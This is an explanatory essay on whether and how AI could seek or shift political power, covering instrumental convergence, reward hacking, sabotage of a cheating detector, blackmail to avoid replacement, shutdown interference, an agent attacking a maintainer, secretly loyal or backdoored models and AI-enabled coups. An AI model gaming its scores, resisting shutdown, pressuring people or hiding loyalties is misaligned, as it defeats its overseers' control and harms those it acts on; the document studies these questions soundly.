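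Death is one reason that regimes change. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An AI system with a ruler's values would not age, and its designers could give its successors the same values. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. Ending succession would matter most to a regime that had already dealt with its other threats.

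Disloyalty is a more common threat, since soldiers and officials can desert a regime or turn on it. Automated forces would remove that danger, but only if their builders had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody has solved it. They argue that a dominant regime would face an easier version, because it could ban rival systems, use AI no smarter than people, and test it for as long as it liked. But a regime still fighting for dominance might have to trust systems it had not had time to check. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to take over, so ordinary politics might not return in that case either.

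The argument about lost information is stronger. Written constitutions outlive the people who could explain how to apply them to unforeseen cases. A stored AI system could be reloaded to explain this, which MacAskill compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Copying also protects data very well. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of an error in the same place, the chance that most of them are wrong is about one in 100,000. However, comparing the copies would not reveal a flaw that all five inherited from the same training.

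Storing a rule perfectly does not prevent drift in Hacker's sense, because someone still has to decide what the old rule means in a changed world. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a rule left unchanged for five years would have to apply to a world with at least fifty years' worth of change. An AI judge would have to learn about the new world, and learning could alter its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the judge often, giving several copies the evidence in different orders, and letting them vote. A very cautious institution could avoid troublesome arguments altogether, or even halt technological progress.

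Outside competition is the hardest cause of change to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime peacefully. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Outside competition would end only if one power or a world government dominated everyone else, or if defence became so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving. MacAskill thinks a dominant power is fairly likely to emerge, because a small lead could grow quickly during rapid AI progress. He acknowledges that defenders' past advantages were all temporary.

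The remedies can also conflict. A regime that halted progress to protect its values would fall behind any rival that kept going, so it could safely halt only once it had no serious rivals.

MacAskill replies that a regime would not need to achieve permanence all at once. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period even though each is twice as long, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stayed at 1% a year, the regime would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

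No historical regime had AGI, so history cannot show which of these calculations is more accurate. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post by a researcher who studies lock-in, notes that there is little empirical work even on AI-enabled coups, one of the more concrete routes to such a regime. The purges under Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, which MacAskill includes among his historical examples, are good evidence that rulers will try to entrench themselves, but none of the three regimes still exists.

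## Do AI systems face the same pull towards influence as firms?

A firm run for profit will seek favourable rules whatever its managers think of politics. Some AI researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek influence for a similar reason. Whatever goal a system pursues, more money, information and freedom to act will usually help it achieve that goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes persuasion among these aims, since a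 system may do better if it can stop others from modifying it. A firm does much the same when it lobbies against a new regulation.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the thesis conflates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will therefore pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, almost any firm could gain from some favourable rule, yet most of the American companies that Cowgill and colleagues studied never lobbied the federal government. The claim that AI systems would cause a catastrophe is much stronger still, because they would have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own.

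### Three outcomes against one

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a mathematical form. Suppose a system must choose between two doors. One leads only to outcome A, and the other leads to a room from which the system can reach B, C or D. We don't know the system's goal, so we draw a reward for each outcome at random from the same range. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the door to the room is the better choice three times in four. If outcome A is shutdown, most goals drawn this way favour staying on.

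The result does not depend on drawing the rewards at random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be shuffled among the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 goes to A in six of them and to B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this kind of counting. Roughly, if the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

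"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the best reward a system could get, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a system with only one available outcome gets 1/2 on average, while a system that can choose between two gets 2/3. This definition is much broader than political power, because a system gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve a range of goals, even if nobody else loses anything.

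More power is not always the better choice, even in the model. In one example, a system can go to a place from which it can reach any of three outcomes, or to a place from which it can reach only two of them. The first place gives it more power but is a detour on the way to the two outcomes reachable from both, so going there is the better choice only one time in three.

The theorem also assumes that a system always acts optimally and can fully observe a world with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely act optimally and that many real tasks are only partly observable. They write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good rewards.

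Thorstad's most convincing objection is to counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged. He puts the value of helping an old lady across the street at 1 and of robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more rearrangements that favour crime. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than from a random shuffle.

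He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the system does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. By the theorem's counting, most goals would then favour entering Dreamland. Either developers could remove the danger by adding pointless options, or counting states is a poor way to predict what a system will do about shutdown in the first place.

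This shows that the theorem is not a forecast, but it leaves open what training produces. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to answer that question in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the system has learned one of the many goals that could explain its good performance in training. They then prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a system facing a new choice about whether to shut down is likely to avoid shutting down. How much this tells us about real systems depends on whether training selects among those goals roughly as they assume.

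*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. In many situations we cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give, so knowing that it tends to seek power doesn't help predict which it will choose. For example, it is hard to say whether a subsidy or a government contract would give a company more power. The tendency is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal better than almost anything else. If so, the argument is least useful for understanding the small favours that make up most lobbying.

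### Changing the judge

A firm can satisfy a regulator by making a safer product or by influencing what the regulator considers safe. A machine-learning system may have a similar choice when its actions affect the people who produce its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the underlying process, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives. This shift can be beneficial, as when an effective collision alarm changes its own data by reducing crashes.

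Now consider a recommender that shows a reader one article a day and earns a point for each click. At first the reader clicks on 50% of general news articles and 30% of angry political ones. Every angry article makes the next one more appealing, raising the chance of a click by two percentage points until it reaches 80%. (These numbers are invented.)

A recommender that optimises only for today's click will always show general news and earn about 50 points in 100 days. One that always shows angry articles does worse at first, but its total catches up after 21 days and reaches 73.5 points by day 100, almost 50% more, because it changes what the reader likes. A recommender with no political views and no concept of manipulation can do this, as long as the reader's taste can change and the recommender's training takes in more than 21 days of results.

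Krueger and colleagues tested a similar idea in a simulated news site. By design, users became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top of the page, and those who disliked the top article came back less often. The recommender learned to predict clicks one step at a time, so its training did not directly reward changing its users. The researchers then ran 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate.

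With this selection process, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the users' interests also changed faster and further. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built in some change, so the finding is only that selection made it larger, and only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Still, selection favoured a side effect that no single recommender had been trained to produce. Competition between firms could likewise favour habits that happen to win over regulators, if companies with those habits survive more often.

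It can also be unclear which of a person's tastes a system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He gives the first one a system shows him −100 points, but seeing it turns him into a believer who gives each later one 100 points. By the third step, the system's total score is positive. The original Bob would never want to be shown this material, even if he became a believer, while the new Bob always wants it. Cultural capture raises the same problem, since a captured bank supervisor sincerely approves of what the banks do.

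Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences an AI system should serve. If the system serves a user's initial preferences, it may lock the user into views they would otherwise have outgrown. If it serves the user's final preferences, it can turn them into someone who is easy to please. All eight rules either led to undesirable influence or were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Training a system to ignore the future does not solve the problem either, because some manipulation works immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away, and a system that ignores the future will not account for readers' later loss of trust.

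How far a company can move its users in this way is something researchers can measure. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in a group of people:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here N is the number of people, z(u) describes what person u does now, and z_f(u) what that person would do if the firm took action f. dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. For example, if a video site's most powerful change to its rankings would alter half its users' viewing by 20 minutes a day and the other half's by 4, its performative power is 12 minutes a day. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that investigators can use the measure to judge a firm's past conduct as well as what it could do in future.

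A firm with little performative power can only learn what people already want. Hardt and colleagues compare it to a company in a competitive market, which has to accept the market price. A firm with a lot of performative power can also profit by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict and sell to. In their theoretical model, a monopolist that can tailor its decisions to each user has the most performative power, and competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce it to zero.

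The same distinction applies to regulation, where a small firm complies with the rules as they are but a large one may find it cheaper to change them. However, performative power measures what a platform could do to its users, so a high value would not show that the platform can influence a legislature.

### Experiments and incidents

Early evidence that AI systems would interfere with their overseers came from simple settings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2016 experiment in which agents disabled their off-switches, and a 2023 experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Researchers have since seen related behaviour in much more capable models and in commercial products.

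In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. As in the recommender example, users rewarded flattery and training produced more of it. Nothing suggests that the model was planning to win people over.

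*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes cheating by models on technical tasks. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring system in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a broader set of tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see exactly how its work would be scored. This suggests that opportunity strongly affects how often a model cheats, though the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

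*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined whether a model that cheats would also undermine the people trying to catch it. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, and trained it on tasks where those methods worked. When they later asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it made the tool less effective in 12% of attempts. Weakening the tool resembles a firm weakening its regulator more closely than ordinary cheating does. But the researchers had taught the model how to cheat, and they largely prevented the wider misconduct by telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks.

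Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would put pressure on a person who had power over them. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals, so these rates don't indicate how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. In a variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

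These results weaken one part of Thorstad's case. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But several models in the Anthropic study wrote that blackmail was wrong and then did it anyway. A model's statements about ethics in a conversation are therefore only weak evidence of how it will act when it has a task, tools and an obstacle.

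Tests of whether models resist shutdown are harder to interpret. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. In 2025 it reported that o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, found that the interference disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and concluded that the models had been confused about which came first. Palisade still found some interference in later tests with clearer instructions. Training that rewards models for finishing tasks would also teach them to remove obstacles, so neither result has to be explained by a wish to survive.

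The experiment closest to politics was *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou. They trained two small language models to write campaign messages that would win votes from simulated voters. In one set of results, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. However, the researchers chose the goal of winning votes, and the voters were also AI models.

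One incident occurred outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the graph-drawing software Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Its anonymous operator later claimed not to have told it to write the post, although its standing instructions had encouraged it to hold strong opinions and push back. If that is true, the agent tried to punish someone for judging its work, but outsiders cannot easily check how much the operator did.

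None of these cases shows an AI system seeking political influence of its own accord. The models acted on a grader, a user, an executive or a volunteer, usually to complete a task or avoid replacement. None tried to change a law or take over a public body, but most had no opportunity to, so this is only modestly reassuring. Still, expecting AI systems to lobby for themselves means extrapolating from much smaller kinds of influence.

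### How much are AI systems like corporations?

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people gave power to artificial agents, such as states and corporations, long before computers existed. These agents can outlive all their members, take on debts that no member owes personally, and act in ways that no member would choose alone. People built them to be more durable and reliable than human beings, and have struggled to control them ever since. For Runciman, the important question is how AI will interact with states and corporations, which already have armies and money.

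The philosopher Christian List gives a more exact reason for calling a company an agent. Suppose three directors agree to lobby against a new rule only if the rule would be costly and lobbying would stop it. One director believes both. Another believes the rule would be costly but lobbying would fail, and the third believes lobbying would work but the rule would not be costly. If the board votes on each reason separately, a majority accepts each one, so the company lobbies. If the board votes directly on lobbying, it decides against it by two to one. The company's decision therefore depends on its procedures as well as its directors' opinions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that companies and some AI systems can both be agents in this sense, and so raise similar questions about responsibility and rights.

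Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, instead compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies in a 2023 essay in *The Economist*. A market condenses what millions of people know into prices, a bureaucracy sorts complicated lives into categories, and a language model condenses an enormous amount of writing. All three can change society profoundly without wanting anything. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, asking whether a language model will seek power is rather like asking whether the price system will. Their comparison fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits an agent that works towards a goal for hours, using email and other tools.

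*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further in the other direction and argues that the law should treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues this on practical grounds, because AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and control what information people see. It doesn't claim that these systems are conscious or should count as persons. These examples show that AI systems have large effects, but not that they seek influence for themselves. A system that decides loans for a bank, for instance, is normally exercising the bank's power.

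AI systems resemble firms most closely in the pressure created by how they are measured. A firm can increase its profit by influencing its regulator, and a model can increase its rating by influencing the person who rates it. This influence can arise without a plan, because markets and training both reinforce behaviour that scores well. In both cases, making the evaluator harder to influence may do more good than looking for bad intentions.

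The comparison between firms and AI systems works less well for goals. A company's accounts show how much profit it makes, and investors and creditors punish it for making too little. Developers reward an AI system for certain behaviour during training, but the finished system may pursue something else. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. It is therefore easier to predict that a firm will seek a tax cut than to predict what an AI system will pursue.

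Firms also keep what they win and can spend it on more influence, whereas an AI system typically owns nothing when its task ends. Training can partly have the same effect as savings, because behaviour that users rated well becomes more common in the next version, which then gets more good ratings. But the developer collects the revenue and decides whether to keep the new version. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update that flattered users.

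The law widens the difference between firms and AI systems. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and sue. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American corporations can also spend without limit on independent election advertising. An AI system generally needs a person or a company to do these things for it. This makes it difficult for an AI system to lobby independently today, but it also means a court cannot fine the system or take away its assets if it causes harm.

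An AI system could have advantages that no firm has. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the copies shared a single goal, they would avoid Olson's free-rider problem, in which members of a group leave the work to others. They would still face it, as people do, if each copy worked only for its own score. A single flaw could also affect every copy. An AI system's speed would help it most when its evaluator is another computer program that gives thousands of scores a day, and less when the evaluator is a legislature, which still has to debate and vote.

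Companies also depend on employees, who can refuse an order, resign or leak documents, as happened to the cigarette companies in 1994. An AI agent does not need a colleague's agreement for each step of a task, but it needs people to supply its electricity and computer chips and to allow it to run, at least for now. The system may remove its controller's need for cooperative staff, but in that case the person or company controlling it gains the power, rather than the AI.

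People could lose influence even if no AI system seeks it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of individuals, groups or humanity as a whole to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on, even if the AI doesn't gain control of anything. A company could also train an AI system to raise profits and find that it had discovered ways to influence officials that no manager had thought of. The company would supply the money, legal standing and lobbyists, and the AI system would not need political ambitions of its own.

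## What does AI change about how power is won and held?

Anyone who wants power over a country has so far needed other people's cooperation. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and officials carry out orders, and campaigners, lobbyists and experts persuade others. All of them can bargain, refuse or leak, which limits what rich people and officeholders can do. Some researchers expect AI to take over much of this work, which would make governments, plotters and companies less dependent on other people. This could happen even if no AI system had political aims.

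### A state that lives off AI profits

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them. People influence a government by voting, but also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has to keep enough of them willing. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of national output. Kulveit and colleagues fear a "gradual disempowerment" in which AI replaces human work in the economy, culture and the state step by step, until people lose their influence over all three without any plot or sudden takeover.

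Rulers who need people have often coerced them instead of pleasing them, as planters in the American South did after slavery ended. Kulveit and colleagues count mass schooling among the things states provided because they needed their citizens. Yet the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, found that governments often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, as unionized workers can.

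The next step in the argument is that AI will produce much of a country's output and therefore generate much of its tax revenue. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, which raises its citizens' future wages by $40 billion. If it taxes wages at 30%, it collects $12 billion, $2 billion more than it spent. If AI then takes over half the work that the schools prepare people for, the wage gain falls to $20 billion and the tax on it to $6 billion. The government now loses $4 billion on the schools, while spending on data centres might still pay for itself.

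Governments are a long way from that point. In 2022, taxes on the profits of all companies, not just AI companies, made up only about 12% of tax revenue in the average OECD country. AI profits may also turn out smaller than the argument assumes. An oil well keeps earning money after it is drilled, but AI developers must keep spending to stay ahead of one another. If competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost, the gains will go to customers, or to the owners of things that stay scarce, such as land, chips and electricity. A government could tax those owners instead of AI companies, and its revenue would still depend less on wages.

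It is also uncertain whether a government that didn't need its citizens' work would neglect them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend around 8% of national income on public pensions, largely because pensioners vote. This is a good reason to doubt that people lose all influence when they stop working. However, pensioners are a minority in states that still depend on everyone else's work, and many of them paid for their pensions while they worked. No country has yet tested whether votes alone would protect people if the state needed almost nobody's work.

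### What oil states can tell us

The closest historical parallel is a government funded mainly by oil. Political scientists call a state that relies more on such income than on taxes a "rentier state". They have long debated whether countries rich in oil or minerals suffer from a "resource curse" that leaves them poorer or less free than they would otherwise be. Writers who expect AI to have a similar effect call it the "intelligence curse".

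Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments taxed little and spent freely, which dampened demands for representation. They also built up their internal security forces. And oil wealth did not move people into industrial and service jobs, which in other countries had made people more likely to press for democracy.

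Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Suppose one country scores 20 out of 100 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a country without oil scores 80 throughout. Comparing the two would link oil with dictatorship, even though finding oil did not change the first country's score. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of their tests linked greater reliance with slightly more democracy.

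Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed the data in 2014 and concluded that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of income that foreign oil companies had been keeping. If this is right, a resource reduces a government's need for its citizens only when the government collects the money. The parallel with AI is then less straightforward, because AI profits will go first to private companies, most of them in a few countries. A government that taxed these companies heavily might come to resemble a modern oil state, but one that taxed them lightly would still need its citizens' money, while the companies grew richer and harder to regulate.

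Norway is strong evidence that oil money need not corrupt a government. Oil and gas have supplied about 30% of state revenue, and by 2025 the country had saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, over $300,000 for each resident. Norway is still one of the world's most democratic countries, but it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) similarly found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is only partly reassuring for rich democracies that are adopting AI, because Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work. Its experience doesn't show what happens when a government needs neither their taxes nor their work.

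Dictatorships that depend on oil revenue also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt spend oil money on their people to stay in power, as Oman's did after a long rebellion. If so, a state that does not need its people's taxes can still have a reason to give them schools and hospitals when they might revolt. AI might remove that incentive too, if it made revolts easy to suppress.

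### Coups with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy. The systems they have in mind would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots capable of replacing soldiers. They acknowledge that such systems are far beyond the AI of 2025.

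Even dictators need other people to fight, govern and work for them, but some coups have needed very few people. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These plotters mainly needed the rest of the army not to stop them.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why armies so often stand aside. He interviewed coup participants for 300 hours and collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle or an election, because each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

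Suppose an officer gains 10 points by ending up on the winning side and loses 10 by ending up on the losing side. He also dislikes the plotters, which takes 2 points off the value of joining them. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, he will join when

20p − 10 − 2 > 10 − 20p

which means when p is above 55%. An officer who likes the plotters, and so gains 2 points by joining them, will do so when p is above 45%. Their politics therefore matter only when the outcome looks close. If the plotters can persuade everyone that success is 70% likely, both officers will join, and the prediction will come true. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact": plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected.

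The bluff can also work against a coup. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup, whose leaders had far more force than their opponents. Boris Yeltsin's side spread word that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain their soldiers would disobey, and cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

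Unlike human officers in a coup, robots that follow one person's orders don't need to guess which side the others will join. A leader who controlled even a few such robots could start with a reliable core, and the human officers would have more reason to think that resistance was hopeless. AI could also help plotters bluff. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

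Orbach thinks Singh underrates beliefs and civilians, and Orbach's examples suggest limits on what AI could do. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major television station and declared victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. A bluff is harder to keep up when people have many sources of information. Automated units could make coups harder if their designers trained them to refuse unlawful orders, since nobody could frighten them into joining what looked like the winning side.

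Davidson and colleagues expect that kind of training to meet resistance. A military will not want weapons that question orders, and the head of state is often its lawful commander. Designers might therefore build systems that obey both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority. The researchers call AI systems that serve one leader above all else "singularly loyal". An open demand for such systems would alarm legislators and judges in a healthy democracy, but a war or other emergency could cut the debate short.

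AI systems might also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve everyone while working for one person. The head of an AI company could tell its systems to build this loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, including ones that armed forces buy. The hardest part is hiding the loyalty. *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model could learn to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a fixed reaction to a date is much simpler than a flexible plan to help one person. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, but the team that could only chat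 with it failed. Whether outsiders could detect a secret loyalty may therefore depend on how much access the company gives them.

Finally, a few people might have powerful AI before anyone else does. Davidson and colleagues cite the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, that company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of a human-level worker. They also cite Davidson's estimate that once AI can do all AI research, there is a 40% chance that the next four months will bring as much progress as three years did before. A rival four months behind would then be unable to compete.

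This depends on one developer getting ahead and staying there. Davidson and colleagues note evidence against that. Only four groups trained the most expensive AI models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has also been falling by about two thirds each year, which helps developers that are behind catch up. Davidson and colleagues still think the number of leading developers is more likely to shrink, because the cost of staying at the front keeps rising and governments may merge projects for security reasons.

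They derive several routes to a coup from these factors. A president could order loyal military robots to carry it out, a company executive could activate robots secretly loyal to the executive, or someone with far better hacking tools could take over systems that were loyal to the state. A company with automated factories could secretly build its own weapons. An elected leader could also avoid force for a long time, using AI for surveillance, propaganda and lawsuits against opponents until no one could stop the leader from dissolving the legislature.

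The plotters would also take a large risk. Someone who seizes a country with AI has to trust the AI to hand over power afterwards and can't easily use people to control it, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong forum discussion *AI-enabled coups*. This should deter careful plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead anyway.

### Persuasion without persuaders

AI can already do some of the work of persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, analysing 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

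In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

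| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best online workers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate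 claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In a fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost more than £23.

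But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers detected no effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

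These experiments are strong evidence that AI can argue in writing better than expert strangers, but weaker evidence that it can swing an election. The participants were paid volunteers who spent about 15 minutes on a conversation, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to start one, and most political messages get a few seconds of attention. The results also may not apply to legislators or regulators, because the participants were members of the public, and officials have their own advisers and usually hear from more than one side.

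If business does best on issues that voters ignore, as Culpepper argued, cheap persuasion of the public would help companies mainly in the high-profile disputes they now tend to lose. It could also help their opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that widely available AI might let small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But AI developers would still decide which positions their models argue for, so they could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

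### Comments from people who did not write

Regulators in many countries must ask the public for comments before they adopt a rule, and automated writing makes it easy to submit fake ones. People were faking comments well before chatbots became common. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million.

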